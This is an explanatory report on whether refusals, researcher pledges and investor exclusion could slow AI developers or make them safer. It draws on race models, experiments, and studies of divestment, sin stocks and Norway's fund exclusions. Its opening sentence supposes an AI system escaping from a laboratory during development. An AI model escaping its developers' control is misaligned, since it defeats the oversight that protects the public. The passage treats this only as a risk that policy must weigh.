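Whether refusing to supply one careful developer helps depends partly on the source of the danger. Slowing that developer reduces the risk if an AI system could escape from any laboratory during development. But if most of the danger comes from whoever builds the most powerful system first, the refusal could do harm by letting a less careful developer get there first.

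Taking resources away from every developer can also backfire. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each company more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses once the number of companies passes a threshold. With few competitors, extra resources can make development safer because companies spend some of them on safety, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A chip boycott in such a market would delay powerful AI but could make it more dangerous.

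### Punishing unsafe developers and rewarding safe ones

The models discussed so far treat a refusal as a loss that happens to a developer. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) instead lets developers respond to each other's conduct. It lists refusing to share or collaborate with companies that ignore safety as one possible punishment.

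In the model, two developers race over many rounds. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost and advances one step, while an unsafe one pays nothing and advances s steps (s > 1). Each round, they also split a small benefit according to speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. An unsafe winner loses everything with probability p. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

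Two unsafe developers move s times as fast as two safe ones but lose their gains with probability p, so they are better off than two safe developers if s(1 − p) is greater than 1. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, this holds when p is below 33%. But unsafe development keeps spreading until p reaches 78%, because an unsafe developer beats a safe one to the prize.

| Risk to an unsafe winner | Without incentives | With punishment | With rewards |
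|---|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Developers choose safety | No change | No change |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe development spreads, though all would gain from safety | Less unsafe development | Less unsafe development if rewards are cheap for their effect |
| Below 33% | Unsafe development spreads, and all gain | Can slow useful development | No change |

A punisher in this model develops safely but slows any rival that was unsafe in the previous round, which also slows the punisher itself. If punishment stops both developers completely, punishers have the advantage over unsafe developers from 33% to 78%. If it cuts the unsafe developer's speed by three quarters and slows the punisher by the same amount, punishers have the advantage above about 56%. Punishment can work even when it greatly slows the punisher, because the slowed unsafe developer takes a long time to collect the prize.

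Punishment reduces unsafe development most when it harms the target severely and the punisher little. When the risk is below 33%, however, it can hold back fast development that would have left everyone better off. Rewards, which speed up safe developers, avoid this problem. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when the risk is unknown and punishment when it is clearly high. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes commitments by developers as another way to avoid excessive punishment.

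The success may not last, because once the unsafe developers have gone, safe developers that never punish do as well as the punishers. If the non-punishers become common, unsafe development can spread again.

Unlike the punishers in the model, engineers and chip makers are not in the race, so refusing costs them wages or sales but doesn't slow a careful developer. The 33% limit assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. If it could also kill bystanders, a much smaller risk would justify slowing development, and the range in which punishment does harm would shrink. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this research, also criticizes the focus on winner-take-all races, since several advanced AI systems might coexist.

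Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analyzing the choices of 338 online participants who played competing companies in pairs. Contrary to the preregistered prediction, raising the maximum risk to an unsafe winner from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. The opponent's previous choice mattered more. For a participant who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80% higher if the opponent had just played unsafe. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was less stable. Both patterns come from exploratory analysis, so they only raise the possibility that a developer that falls behind after a refusal will cut corners to catch up.

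### Conditional pledges

A developer that slows down voluntarily needs its rivals to do the same. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the leader slows and its rival also slows after catching up, both can stay within safe limits. But if the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. In one of the paper's examples, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit by slowing and 0.3448 by racing immediately, so it races.

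Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their most capable models, because a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival finds out. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. But those teams choose a safety level only once and, unlike the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, cannot punish a rival for speeding up later.

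Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race by themselves. In July 2026, AI researchers published a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing development across the whole frontier, according to Fortune (2026). The letter did not commit anyone to stopping work.

A conditional pledge binds its signers only if enough others sign too. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted online in May 2026, proposes a pledge under which researchers would stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months once a set number of employees at every frontier developer had signed. Signers could take leave, walk out, or do only safety research at work. A website would verify their employment and publish running totals, but keep their names secret until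 the pledge took effect.

Suppose the pledge requires 300 signatures at each developer. If only 299 sign at one, nobody has to stop work and no employer learns who signed. Requiring signatures at each developer also reduces the risk of helping a less careful rival. In the earlier example, a walkout that delayed both A and B by three months would leave A two months ahead. If the pledge instead required 600 signatures in total, all of them could come from A.

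Requiring signatures at every developer lets the employees of any one of them block the whole plan. People who worry about AI risk may avoid working at the least careful companies, and those who work at a careful one may think it irresponsible to stop while others continue. The proposal's provisional list includes Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as the three best-known developers. Researchers in China could face government scrutiny as well as lose their jobs. Leaving Chinese companies out would make the pledge easier to trigger but give them time to catch up. One commenter estimated that the developers he trusted least were only two to five months behind, so a year-long pause would need their staff too.

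Signers could also be fired, and those in the United States on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The proposal includes no completely safe way to verify a work email address without the employer finding out. Nothing would force signers to keep their promise, although breaking it would be embarrassing if their names were published.

Even a successful walkout might not slow AI much. The same commenter suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, and the author agreed that researchers' influence could be shrinking. If a fifth of a developer's researchers left for six months and their colleagues covered half their work, the developer would lose about 18 days of progress.

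The proposal relies mainly on the walkout drawing the attention of governments and the public. It sets no specific conditions for developers, and the walkout would last just as long if they improved their testing the next day. If staff instead pledged to stop work only at developers that refuse to let outside evaluators test their models, each developer could keep its staff by allowing the tests.

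## Experiments and surveys on how investors and companies respond

An exclusion threshold can influence a company only if its managers know about it and want to avoid exclusion. Past cases are a poor guide to whether they do, because investors can choose to press for changes that a company was already planning. Random assignment solves this problem, because if a lottery decides which companies an investor contacts, any later difference between those companies and the others must come from the contact or from chance.

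### A letter to 300 companies

Heeb and Kölbel (2024), in *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, ran such a lottery with an index provider, a business that designs baskets of shares for investment funds to copy. The provider's climate indices favored companies with a science-based target, a plan to cut emissions in line with the Paris Agreement. A nonprofit, the Science Based Targets initiative, checks these plans. A company can first send the initiative a written promise to submit a plan within two years. Under the main index rules, companies with neither a target nor a promise would lose weight in the indices each year and drop out in March 2025, while those with only a promise would drop out in March 2030.

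The experiment covered 1,227 companies that had neither a promise nor a target. Heeb and Kölbel left out some of the world's largest emitters because investors in a big campaign were already pressing them. The provider could write to only 300 companies, so the researchers chose these at random within each country. In February 2022 the provider's chief executive wrote to the chairperson of each one, explaining that the company needed a verified target to stay in the indices, setting out the schedule, and asking for a promise by the end of the year. The chief executive also mentioned that investors with several trillion dollars backed the strictest index.

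| Status after one year | 300 companies that got the letter | 927 companies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Promise or verified target | 21.0% | 15.7% |
| Promise only | 17.0% | 11.2% |
| Verified target | 4.0% | 4.5% |

If the letter had made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the top row would have appeared about 4% of the time. Heeb and Kölbel estimate that the letter made companies 33% more likely to respond, with a 90% confidence interval from 6% to 64%. That is about 16 extra companies out of 300, though the true number could be anywhere from 3 to 30.

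After one year, the extra companies had only made promises. Promises are easy to make, although breaking one is embarrassing because the initiative publicly lists the company as "removed". A verified target takes longer to prepare, so a year was too short to tell whether the companies would follow through.

Longer-term results are more encouraging. In *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action* (2024, since updated), Kölbel and Heeb report that the letter raised the share of companies with a promise or target by 6.4 percentage points within two years and lowered reported emissions by about 18% after four years. They detected no effect on the companies' market value, so share prices alone would not have revealed these changes.

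The emissions result is the best evidence that the letter led to action, but it is surprisingly large. Even if the extra 6.4% of companies had cut their emissions to zero, the average cut across all the companies that got the letter would have been only 6.4%. The rest of the cut would have to come from companies that would have promised anyway or never promised, from changes in how companies count emissions, or from chance. Some of the cut may also come from companies selling dirty plants to other owners.

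### How much the threat mattered

All 1,227 companies faced the same exclusion rules, whether or not they got a letter. The experiment therefore measures the effect of telling companies about an existing threat. It can't show how much the threat itself contributed, because no group got the same request without the risk of exclusion. Some chairpersons may have responded only because a chief executive had written to them.

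Very little money was directly at stake. Funds that copied the indices held about $100 million in total, or roughly $51,000 per company in the indices, while the companies in the experiment were worth about $24 billion on average. Much larger investors had licensed the indices, but neither the researchers nor the companies knew how much of those investors' money tracked the indices. A chairperson could reasonably have feared losing more than $51,000, or worried about the company's reputation.

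Heeb and Kölbel suggest that funds which already screen companies should tell those companies the screening rules. A fund with a safety threshold for AI developers could write to each developer with the developer's current score and the cheapest way to raise it. Sending these letters would cost the fund almost nothing.

Such a letter might persuade a developer to publish a safety plan, which resembles the promise in the experiment. Delaying a model is a much bigger request. Anthropic spends $54 million a day on research computing, so a month without research would leave about $1.6 billion of computing unused. Heeb and Kölbel caution that their result may not apply to expensive reforms.

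There are too few frontier developers to repeat the experiment on them. Suppose there were six, and three chosen at random got a letter. Even if those three complied and the others didn't, there would be a one in 20 chance of that result if the letters had no effect.

### Paying for impact or for clean hands

Some investors avoid a harmful company because they want it to do less harm, and others because they don't want to profit from the harm. *The moral preferences of investors* (Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment designed to tell these motives apart. Online participants started with $2 of their own and $1 set aside for a charity they had chosen, then bid on shares in three imaginary companies. One company gave part of its profit to the charity, another took money from the charity and paid it to shareholders, and the third did neither. A computer drew a random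 price, and anyone who had bid more than that bought the share at the drawn price, so participants had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the share was worth.

For some participants, the charity gained or lost the money whether or not they bought the share, so a higher bid could not help the charity, and any extra they paid went to the experimenters. They still bid 37 cents more for each dollar that a company gave away. A company that donated 40 cents therefore attracted bids about 15 cents higher than one that paid the same dividend and donated nothing. For the other participants, the charity gained or lost only if they bought the share, and they bid 55 cents more per dollar. All 832 participants had passed a quiz on the rules, so confusion is unlikely to explain the higher bids.

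Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that their participants wanted clean hands and showed no sign of seeking impact. The second part of that conclusion is too strong. The 18-cent difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13), but the reported standard errors are also compatible with a true difference anywhere from about −5 to 41 cents. The experiment does show that people will pay for clean hands even when paying has no impact, and multiplying the stakes by five did not change this pattern.

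Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023), in *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, studied choices closer to real investing. They measured how much more investors would pay for a sustainable investment than for a financially identical ordinary one, and varied how much good the sustainable one did. Investors paid a substantial premium, but even dedicated impact investors did not pay significantly more for greater impact. When investors could compare several sustainable investments, they paid more for those that did more good, but they responded to how the investments ranked against each other rather than to the absolute amount of good.

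Bonnefon's participants, by contrast, bid in proportion to the size of the donation. Dollars given to a charity are probably easier to judge than a fund's effect on emissions. Bonnefon and colleagues also note that investors in the other experiment may not have known whether their choice affected emissions.

Investors' beliefs about impact are often wrong. *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing* (Heeb, Kölbel and Weder, 2025) asked retail investors and academic experts how much of an average person's carbon footprint a €10,000 green investment would offset. The median answer was 10% among retail investors and 2% among experts, whose most common answer was zero. Retail investors who learned the experts' views lowered their estimates and were willing to pay less for a green fund. They evidently care whether their money does some good, even if they give little thought to how much.

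Impact may matter more to investors when companies issue new shares. In *Investor Valuation for Socially Responsible Assets*, Brodback, Guenster and colleagues (2025) ran a laboratory share issue in which some assets came with donations to charity, and participants valued the donations. In an earlier version of the paper, where the donation happened only if the asset was issued, participants valued large expected donations but not small ones.

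### Boycotts in laboratory markets

*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* comes closer to a boycott, although its participants traded products instead of shares. In this laboratory market, sellers posted prices and consumers could choose among products or buy nothing. Some products harmed people outside the market, and socially responsible choices by sellers and consumers reduced that harm. However, Bonnefon and colleagues cite a less hopeful experiment by Falk and Szech, in which people would give up less money to save a mouse's life when they were trading in a market.

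Product boycotts have an advantage over share boycotts because losing a customer directly reduces a seller's revenue. A laboratory test of exclusion would need investors who can buy the shares that others refuse and a company that can pay to reform. *ESG Voting* describes a laboratory share market with a costly reform, but participants vote on the reform after trading, so it tests engagement rather than exclusion.

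### Thresholds that change nothing

An investor who wants to avoid complicity has little reason to ask whether a threshold changes companies' behavior. Suppose two funds use a safety score from 0 to 100. Fund A excludes developers that score below 60 and tells them so. Several score just under 60, which gives them a reason to improve, but the fund may miss profitable shares in the meantime. Fund B excludes developers that score below 20. This rules out only one small developer that few investors wanted, so the fund gives up almost nothing. If customers pay the same fee for either fund because both avoid "unsafe AI", the company that runs them has a strong reason to offer Fund B. A threshold of 95 would avoid complicity just as well, but it would be too high to influence any developer.

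Clean-hands investors have one advantage over the investor in Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier's model who cares only about reducing harm. They don't mind helping a reformed company grow, so a company can expect them to return once it meets the threshold. They can therefore be useful if somebody else sets the threshold at the right level.

In a 2020 review, Heeb and three co-authors advised investors to screen out companies that lack specific practices they could adopt at reasonable cost. For an AI developer, one such practice might be letting outsiders test each model before release. Heeb and Kölbel add in slides from 2021 that screening companies on their conduct can produce only incremental change. If making AI safe requires a developer to stop training larger models, such a screen would not be enough.

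People who feel they have done their part by investing responsibly might also lose interest in regulation. Heeb and colleagues tested this on 2,051 people shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law. Offering them a climate-friendly fund did not reduce their political donations or their intention to vote for the law.

### What fund managers will give up

Many investors leave these decisions to professional managers, who are even less willing to give up returns. In *Sustainable Investing in Practice*, Edmans, Gosling and Jenter (2026) asked 509 managers of active share funds how much long-term return they would let a company sacrifice to improve its environmental and social performance. The survey ran between November 2023 and February 2024.

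Only 27% of the fund managers surveyed would accept a loss of even one basis point (0.01%) a year, and 30% of those managing sustainable funds would. For a developer with $50 billion of shareholders' money, one basis point is $5 million a year. Another 33% of managers explicitly refused any sacrifice, many citing their legal duty to clients, and 40% answered that good companies face no trade-off. The 27% may overstate willingness to accept long-term losses, since only five of the 24 managers who explained why they would accept a loss clearly meant a long-term one.

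Yet about 72% of managers had changed what they bought, how they voted or what they raised with companies because of fund rules, company policies, client wishes or concern for their reputation. These constraints reduced returns, or were likely to, for between 30% and 55% of all managers. A pension fund that wants to exclude unsafe AI developers should therefore write the exclusion into its contract with the manager instead of hoping that the manager shares its concern.

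Badly written rules can hinder reform. A third of the sustainable managers had avoided companies with poor records that they believed they could have improved, and 30% had avoided the best companies in a bad industry. One manager had to sell a holding in an air-conditioning company because a tiny part of its revenue came from supplying its country's defense ministry with white phosphorus, which can be used as a weapon. A long-term contract obliged the company to continue the supply, so the sale was unlikely to change the company's conduct. The manager's firm banned such holdings because the public judges a fund by what it owns.

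The managers answered anonymously, so they had less reason to exaggerate their principles, and some made remarks that would have upset their clients. But only about 8% to 12% of those contacted replied, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The questions were also about environmental and social issues in general. A manager who thinks an AI disaster could wipe out the whole portfolio might accept a larger sacrifice.

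Their voting records suggest otherwise, since 78% had voted for a shareholder proposal that would not affect a company's value, but only 27% had ever supported one that would lower it even slightly. Of that 27%, just 16% said they expected the proposal to benefit other companies they owned. Many of these managers could support a proposal to publish safety tests, but for most of them, voting to delay a profitable model would mean accepting a loss in a company's value for the first time.

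## Studies of share prices and financing costs after exclusion

In theory, a company that investors refuse to own should have a lower share price and pay more to raise capital. Researchers have tested this by studying boycotts, exclusion lists and routine sales by sustainability funds. Several found that share prices barely moved or soon recovered, while others found that shunned shares earned several percentage points a year more than comparable ones. These findings are compatible because shunned shares can earn high returns for reasons other than exclusion.

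### What a share price can reveal

Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $5 a share next year, and the dividend will grow by 3% a year forever. If investors want a return of 8% a year, the share is worth $100:

price = dividend ÷ (required return − growth) = 5 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03)

If some investors then refuse to hold the company and the rest require a 9% annual return, the price falls to about $83. Anyone who buys at that price can expect to earn 9% a year. Exclusion should therefore cause existing shareholders a loss while the price is falling and lead to higher returns afterwards.

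An event study looks for the fall. The researcher works out how a share usually moves with the market, then calculates how much of each day's movement the market doesn't explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (safe return + β × (market return − safe return))

β (beta) measures how strongly the share responds to the market. If β is 1.2 and the market rises 1% in a day, the share should rise about 1.2%, since the safe return for one day is close to zero. If it rises only 0.2%, the abnormal return is −1%. The researcher adds up each company's daily abnormal returns over a chosen period, then averages the totals across all the excluded companies. A drop in price that reverses within days suggests a temporary glut of shares, while a lasting drop suggests that investors now want a higher return or expect lower profits.

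Event studies can easily miss small effects. In the example, raising the required return by one basis point lowers the $100 price by only 20 cents. Suppose each share moves about 2% a day for other reasons specific to that company. A study that followed 100 exclusions for 40 trading days each would then have a margin of error of about 2.5% either way, so it could miss an increase of 13 basis points in the cost of capital.

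High returns in later years are also hard to interpret. The Danish pension fund PFA stopped excluding large European arms companies in 2022, and its defense investments returned 371% over the next 34 months, against 38% for a broad world index, according to the pensions magazine IPE. European governments were rearming after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the companies did much better than investors had expected. The 371% return is therefore not a good measure of how much exclusion had raised the companies' cost of capital.

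### The boycott of South Africa

Under apartheid, South Africa's white minority government segregated people by race and denied the black majority the vote. Campaigners abroad wanted companies to leave and banks to stop lending there, and pressed universities, churches, cities and pension funds to sell shares in companies that stayed. Some investors were willing to keep shares in companies that followed the Sullivan Principles, a code drawn up in 1977 by the American minister Leon Sullivan that asked companies to desegregate their workplaces and pay black and white workers equally for equal work. In 1986 the US Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which restricted trade with South Africa and bank lending to it. In 1987 Sullivan too called on companies to leave.

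Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, studied how share prices responded to new laws and shareholder pressure against doing business in South Africa, and to companies' own withdrawals. They found little discernible effect on banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's financial markets. They also found weak evidence that institutions owned more of a company's shares after it left the country.

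Their explanation is that most of the companies did very little business in South Africa. If the country supplied 1% of a company's profits, leaving would cost it at most about 1% of its value, which is hard to see in a share price. A company could satisfy the anti-apartheid campaign by selling a small subsidiary, but an AI developer that stopped training frontier models would give up its main business.

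The Daily Bruin (2014), a student newspaper in Los Angeles, reported on a 2014 lecture in which Welch said that even the 1986 act had no statistically significant effect on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange. A student campaigner who attended said divestment was a political tool, not an economic one. Share prices can't test that claim. If selling shares helped persuade Congress to pass the act, the campaign had a political effect even though investors lost nothing. Whether the act then helped to end apartheid is a separate question, but Welch's result makes it less likely that it did so by damaging South African companies.

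### Tobacco, alcohol and gambling

Many investors have avoided tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies for decades, so researchers have much longer records to study than a single boycott provides. *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) compared these companies in the United States with companies in similar industries from 1965 to 2006. The avoided shares earned about 29 basis points a month more, or 3.5% a year, after allowing for differences such as company size. Their prices were also 15% to 20% lower relative to measures such as book value.

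Institutions owned about 23% of the shunned companies' shares, compared with 28% of similar companies' shares. Mutual funds and independent advisers held as much as usual, so the gap came from investors more exposed to public scrutiny, such as pension funds and universities. Hong and Kacperczyk conclude that avoidance by these investors lowered share prices and raised later returns.

The gap in ownership looks too small to explain so much extra return. When institutions hold 23% instead of 28%, everyone else holds 77% instead of 72%, or about 7% more. If the shunned companies made up 5% of the market and their returns had a correlation of 0.8 with those of the rest of the market, that difference would add less than one basis point a year to their returns under Berk and van Binsbergen's formula.

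Some of the return may have compensated investors for the risk of lawsuits. Tobacco companies faced huge legal claims until they settled with US state governments in 1997, and investors who held on may have done better than they expected. When Hong and Kacperczyk left tobacco out, shares in the other shunned companies still returned 2.5% a year more than shares in similar companies. They acknowledge that gambling companies may also have had unexpectedly good news. In Canada and seven European markets, shunned shares also beat others by about 2.5% a year, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

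Luo and Balvers (2017), in *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk*, offer another explanation. The amount of money that responsible investors control changes over time, so the prices of shunned shares can rise and fall together, and other investors want extra return for this risk. The extra return remained after they controlled for lawsuits and several other factors, and it also appeared in companies that nobody was boycotting. This makes the cost of exclusion harder to measure, because the comparison companies may be paying part of it. Luo and Balvers also describe earlier suggestions that these industries face little competition, or that their shares are underpriced when first sold.

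A later study by Eccles and colleagues added weapons and fossil fuel companies to the list. It found no significant difference in valuations or the cost of new shares, but shunned companies paid significantly more for new debt. That could matter to an AI developer that borrows to build data centers, even if its share price does not fall.

### Companies that Norway's fund excluded

Norway's Oil Fund provides a more precise test because the Council on Ethics published the name of each excluded company and the date of its exclusion. In *The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions*, Berle, He and Ødegaard (2025) studied the 189 companies that the fund excluded between 2005 and 2021, with share-price data for 184 of them. They calculated how much more the shares earned than their risk and other common patterns would predict, such as the often higher returns of shares that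 are cheap relative to book value.

| Companies | Extra return per year |
|---|---|
| All excluded companies | 5.2% |
| Excluded for conduct | 8.5% |
| Excluded for products | 3.4% |
| Later readmitted, while still excluded | 5.6% |
| Later readmitted, after readmission | 0.4% |

These figures give every company equal weight. Weighting companies by size raises the first one to 6.9%.

By 2025, the same researchers reported no evidence that the fund's decisions had caused excluded companies' higher cost of capital, although the table seems to show that exclusion is expensive and that readmission removes the cost. Their 2022 presentation, *Expected returns of ESG excluded stocks*, had concluded that excluded companies had a higher long-term cost of capital and tried to get back to a lower one.

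The event study by Berle and colleagues is the main reason for doubt. If exclusion had raised a company's required return by five percentage points, the $100 share in the earlier example would have fallen to $50. The fund owned an average of 1.5% of the companies it invested in, and it sold its shares before each announcement. Prices dipped early in the two months before the announcement, then drifted upward. They dipped again when the Council announced the exclusion, but a week later the drop was no longer statistically significant. Berle and colleagues cite three other event studies that found average falls of 0.2%, 1.0% and 1.7% in the days around an announcement. Even if a fall of 1.7% had lasted, it would have raised the required return in the example by only about 0.09 percentage points.

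The companies also earned a similar extra return in the two years before the fund excluded them, although that estimate was not statistically significant. This suggests that something else about the companies, or their general unpopularity with investors, explains most of the 5.2%. Berle and colleagues suggest that the announcements moved prices so little because the Council relied mainly on public information, so investors could already know, for example, which companies mined coal.

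The drop after readmission is uncertain because few companies were readmitted. The 0.4% figure has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points either way, so the extra return may not have disappeared.

Avoidance by many investors could still be costly to a company even if Norway's decisions alone were not. Berle and colleagues treat the 5% as a possible upper limit on the return difference linked to ethical exclusion, so the true effect could be much smaller.

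### Index changes, fund sales and pledges

Berk and van Binsbergen found no detectable effect on the share prices of companies that joined or left a socially responsible version of an American share index. Their predicted 0.44 basis point increase in the cost of capital would lower a $100 share by about 9 cents in the earlier example, which is too little for any event study to detect reliably. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect, but it can't distinguish a tiny one from zero.

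*The effect of Divestment from ESG Exchange Traded Funds*, by Gehricke, Aschakulporn and colleagues, found larger effects with a much bigger sample. It followed 176 exchange-traded funds with environmental, social or governance goals from 2013 to 2022. Most of these funds copy an index, so they sell their shares in a company when the index drops it. The study counted 45,397 cases in which a fund sold all its shares in a company, in a sample of 12,071 companies.

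Companies had lower returns after the funds sold, especially when many funds sold in the same quarter. The losses did not reverse over the next five quarters. The cost of capital also rose after coordinated sales, though more slowly, and the cost of debt took the longest to change. We would expect this pattern if the funds' selling raised companies' financing costs.

But the funds did not choose companies at random. Suppose a mining company has a fatal accident that closes its largest mine. The index provider lowers its safety rating, several funds sell, and the company's profits fall for the next year. The company's share price and credit would have suffered even if every fund had kept its shares. Companies that shrink or get into financial trouble may also drop out of several indices at once. Gehricke and colleagues interpret their results as an effect of divestment, but a study that separated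 the effect of the sales from the effect of the bad news behind them would be more convincing.

Public pledges to sell have a similar problem, although an institution can make one without any new scandal at the company. By 2022, more than 1,500 institutions worth a combined $40 trillion, only a fraction of it in fossil fuels, had promised to give up some or all of their fossil fuel investments. Dordi and Weber, cited by Gehricke and colleagues, found that the share prices of fossil fuel companies fell significantly over one-day and ten-day periods around such announcements. A ten-day fall may be the start of a lasting change or just a reaction to the headlines.

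Shell's 2017 annual report warned that continued divestment could have "a material adverse effect on the price of our securities". Companies list many unlikely dangers in these reports to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what Shell's managers believed. The numbers they used when deciding what to build would be better evidence.

### What managers think money costs

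Companies pay for most investments out of past profits. Investors don't charge a stated rate for this money, so managers have to estimate what return their shareholders would want. Gormsen, Huber and Oh (2024), in *Climate Capitalists*, collected these estimates from records of conference calls in which companies discuss their finances with investors. They used environmental scores from the rating agency MSCI to divide the companies into a greener and a browner half.

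Until 2016 green and brown companies gave similar estimates. Green companies' estimates then fell faster, and between 2016 and 2023 they averaged about one percentage point below those of brown companies. The rates that companies used to judge new projects moved apart by a similar amount. Differences in size, debt, profitability and sensitivity to the market did not explain the gap.

Gormsen and colleagues also read the investor presentations of the 200 largest energy and utility companies. In 53 of them they found separate rates for different divisions, and the rate for renewable energy averaged about one percentage point lower than the rate for fossil fuels. Since the same company used both rates, the first result is less likely to have come from an unrelated difference between green and brown companies.

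The evidence that sustainable investors caused the gap is weaker. The gap closely followed the amount of money in sustainable funds, with a correlation of 0.95. But both were rising, as were expectations of stricter climate laws, which would make a new coal plant riskier regardless of investors' views on coal. A wind farm with a 15-year contract to sell its power may also have steadier income than an oil field. Gormsen and colleagues say their results are consistent with an effect of sustainable investing but do not prove one.

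Gormsen and colleagues put 18 recent estimates from studies of share returns on a common scale. The estimates ranged from expected returns four percentage points higher for brown companies than for green ones to seven points lower. They vary too much to confirm or rule out a one-point gap.

### How the predicted and perceived effects fit together

The perceived gap of 100 basis points is more than 200 times the 0.44 basis points that Berk and van Binsbergen predicted, but the two figures measure different things. The prediction covers only the effect of investors with 2% of all wealth refusing to hold certain shares. The managers' gap includes every reason they may have for thinking green financing is cheaper, from new climate laws to investors willing to accept lower returns on a solar farm.

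Managers may also overreact to investors' preferences. Gormsen and colleagues note that companies often don't set their cost of capital the way standard theory recommends. A chief financial officer who hears at every meeting that investors love renewable energy might cut the required return by a full percentage point, even if the share price justifies a cut of only a few basis points.

An overreaction by managers can still change what a company builds. If an energy company's managers think shareholders want an 8% return, they will not use the company's profits to build a gas plant that would earn 7.5%, even if shareholders would have accepted 7%. When the company sells new shares, however, the market price determines how much money it raises.

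The effect of exclusion on an AI developer depends largely on whether its managers think investors will accept a lower return on safer projects. An energy company can require different returns from wind and oil projects, but a developer that trains a single main model has no obvious way to separate its projects this way. A higher financing cost for the whole company would therefore discourage both new data centers and safety work.

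Even a full percentage point's difference in the cost of capital would have little effect on some safety decisions. Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in $1 billion of profit and could delay the release by three months for more testing. Waiting would cost about $23.5 million if its cost of capital were 10%, and about $21.3 million if it were 9%. The lower rate would save only $2.2 million, and the developer might lose far more than that if a rival won over its customers during the delay.

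## Studies of what excluded firms did next

Some companies pollute less after investors exclude them, but they might have done so anyway, since companies that nobody excluded also cut pollution. For example, if a fund drops a coal power company in 2016 and the company closes a plant in 2019, the reason might be that the plant was old or gas had become cheaper. A good study therefore compares the company with similar ones that kept their investors, lenders or insurers. Such studies have found the clearest changes where banks and insurers stopped financing and insuring coal, and much less evidence of change where investors only avoided a company's shares.

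### Companies that Norway's fund excluded

The number of excluded companies that Norway's Oil Fund later readmitted is a rough count of those that reformed. Berle and colleagues found that only 14% of the 189 excluded companies, or about 26, changed enough for the fund to lift the exclusion.

The true effect could be smaller than this, since a company that ended forced labor may have done so because a government prosecuted it. It could also be larger, since a power producer that cut coal from 60% to 35% of its income would have changed a great deal but still exceeded the fund's 30% threshold. If exclusion did lead some companies to reform, it probably didn't do so by raising their cost of capital, because Berle and colleagues found no evidence that exclusion caused the high returns on excluded shares.

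Chowdhury, Otchere and Uddin (2025), in *Are exclusions by large public investors effective...?*, reach the more hopeful conclusion that exclusion compels companies to become more responsible. Their conference paper covers 156 companies that the fund excluded up to 2019. After exclusion, the companies' carbon ratio fell, their environmental and social ratings improved, and they spent more on equipment and research. The changes were larger after 2015 and in countries where people were more aware of climate risks.

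That conclusion is too strong. After the Paris climate agreement of 2015, companies in climate-conscious countries faced new pressure from governments and customers, not only from investors. Chowdhury and colleagues control for differences between industries, but that would not remove the effect of a new climate law in one country. The sample of 156 companies also probably includes tobacco and weapons makers, which the fund excluded for reasons other than emissions. If exclusion had made capital more expensive, the companies should have spent less on equipment, but they spent more. A wish to repair their reputations would explain this better.

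### Funds that own well-behaved companies

Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023), in *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?*, read the documents of 134 responsible investment funds and found that 81% told customers they improve the companies they own. The funds did own companies with less pollution, safer workplaces and more women on their boards. To test whether the funds had caused these differences, the researchers used the star ratings that the research company Morningstar gives to investment funds.

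The stars depend only on a fund's past risk-adjusted returns, so a tiny difference in those returns can separate a four-star fund from a three-star one. Heath and colleagues matched each responsible fund with ordinary funds that had almost the same returns but one fewer star. The extra star left the responsible funds with about 23% more money, which they generally spread across the shares they already owned. The companies in their portfolios therefore gained responsible shareholders for a reason unrelated to their own conduct.

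Heath and colleagues tracked 18 measures of firms' conduct, including toxic releases, injuries and employees' reviews of their employers. None changed significantly after the researchers corrected for testing so many measures. Pollution, employee ratings and board diversity also showed no significant change after two or three years. Funds that claimed to press companies for improvements did no better than funds that didn't.

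But the extra money gave responsible funds very little influence. They owned an average of 0.27% of each company, and 23% more money would raise that to only 0.33%, a change few managers would notice. Heath and colleagues could reliably detect only changes in total emissions of about 18% or more, so they could have missed a smaller one. Their study also doesn't test exclusion, because it covers the companies that responsible funds buy rather than those that investors refuse to own.

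The study shows why a badly behaved company might not improve. Responsible funds bought shares in companies that already behaved well and gave no extra weight to recent improvement. They would not have invested in a chemical maker that cut its pollution by a third unless the cut placed it among the cleanest companies.

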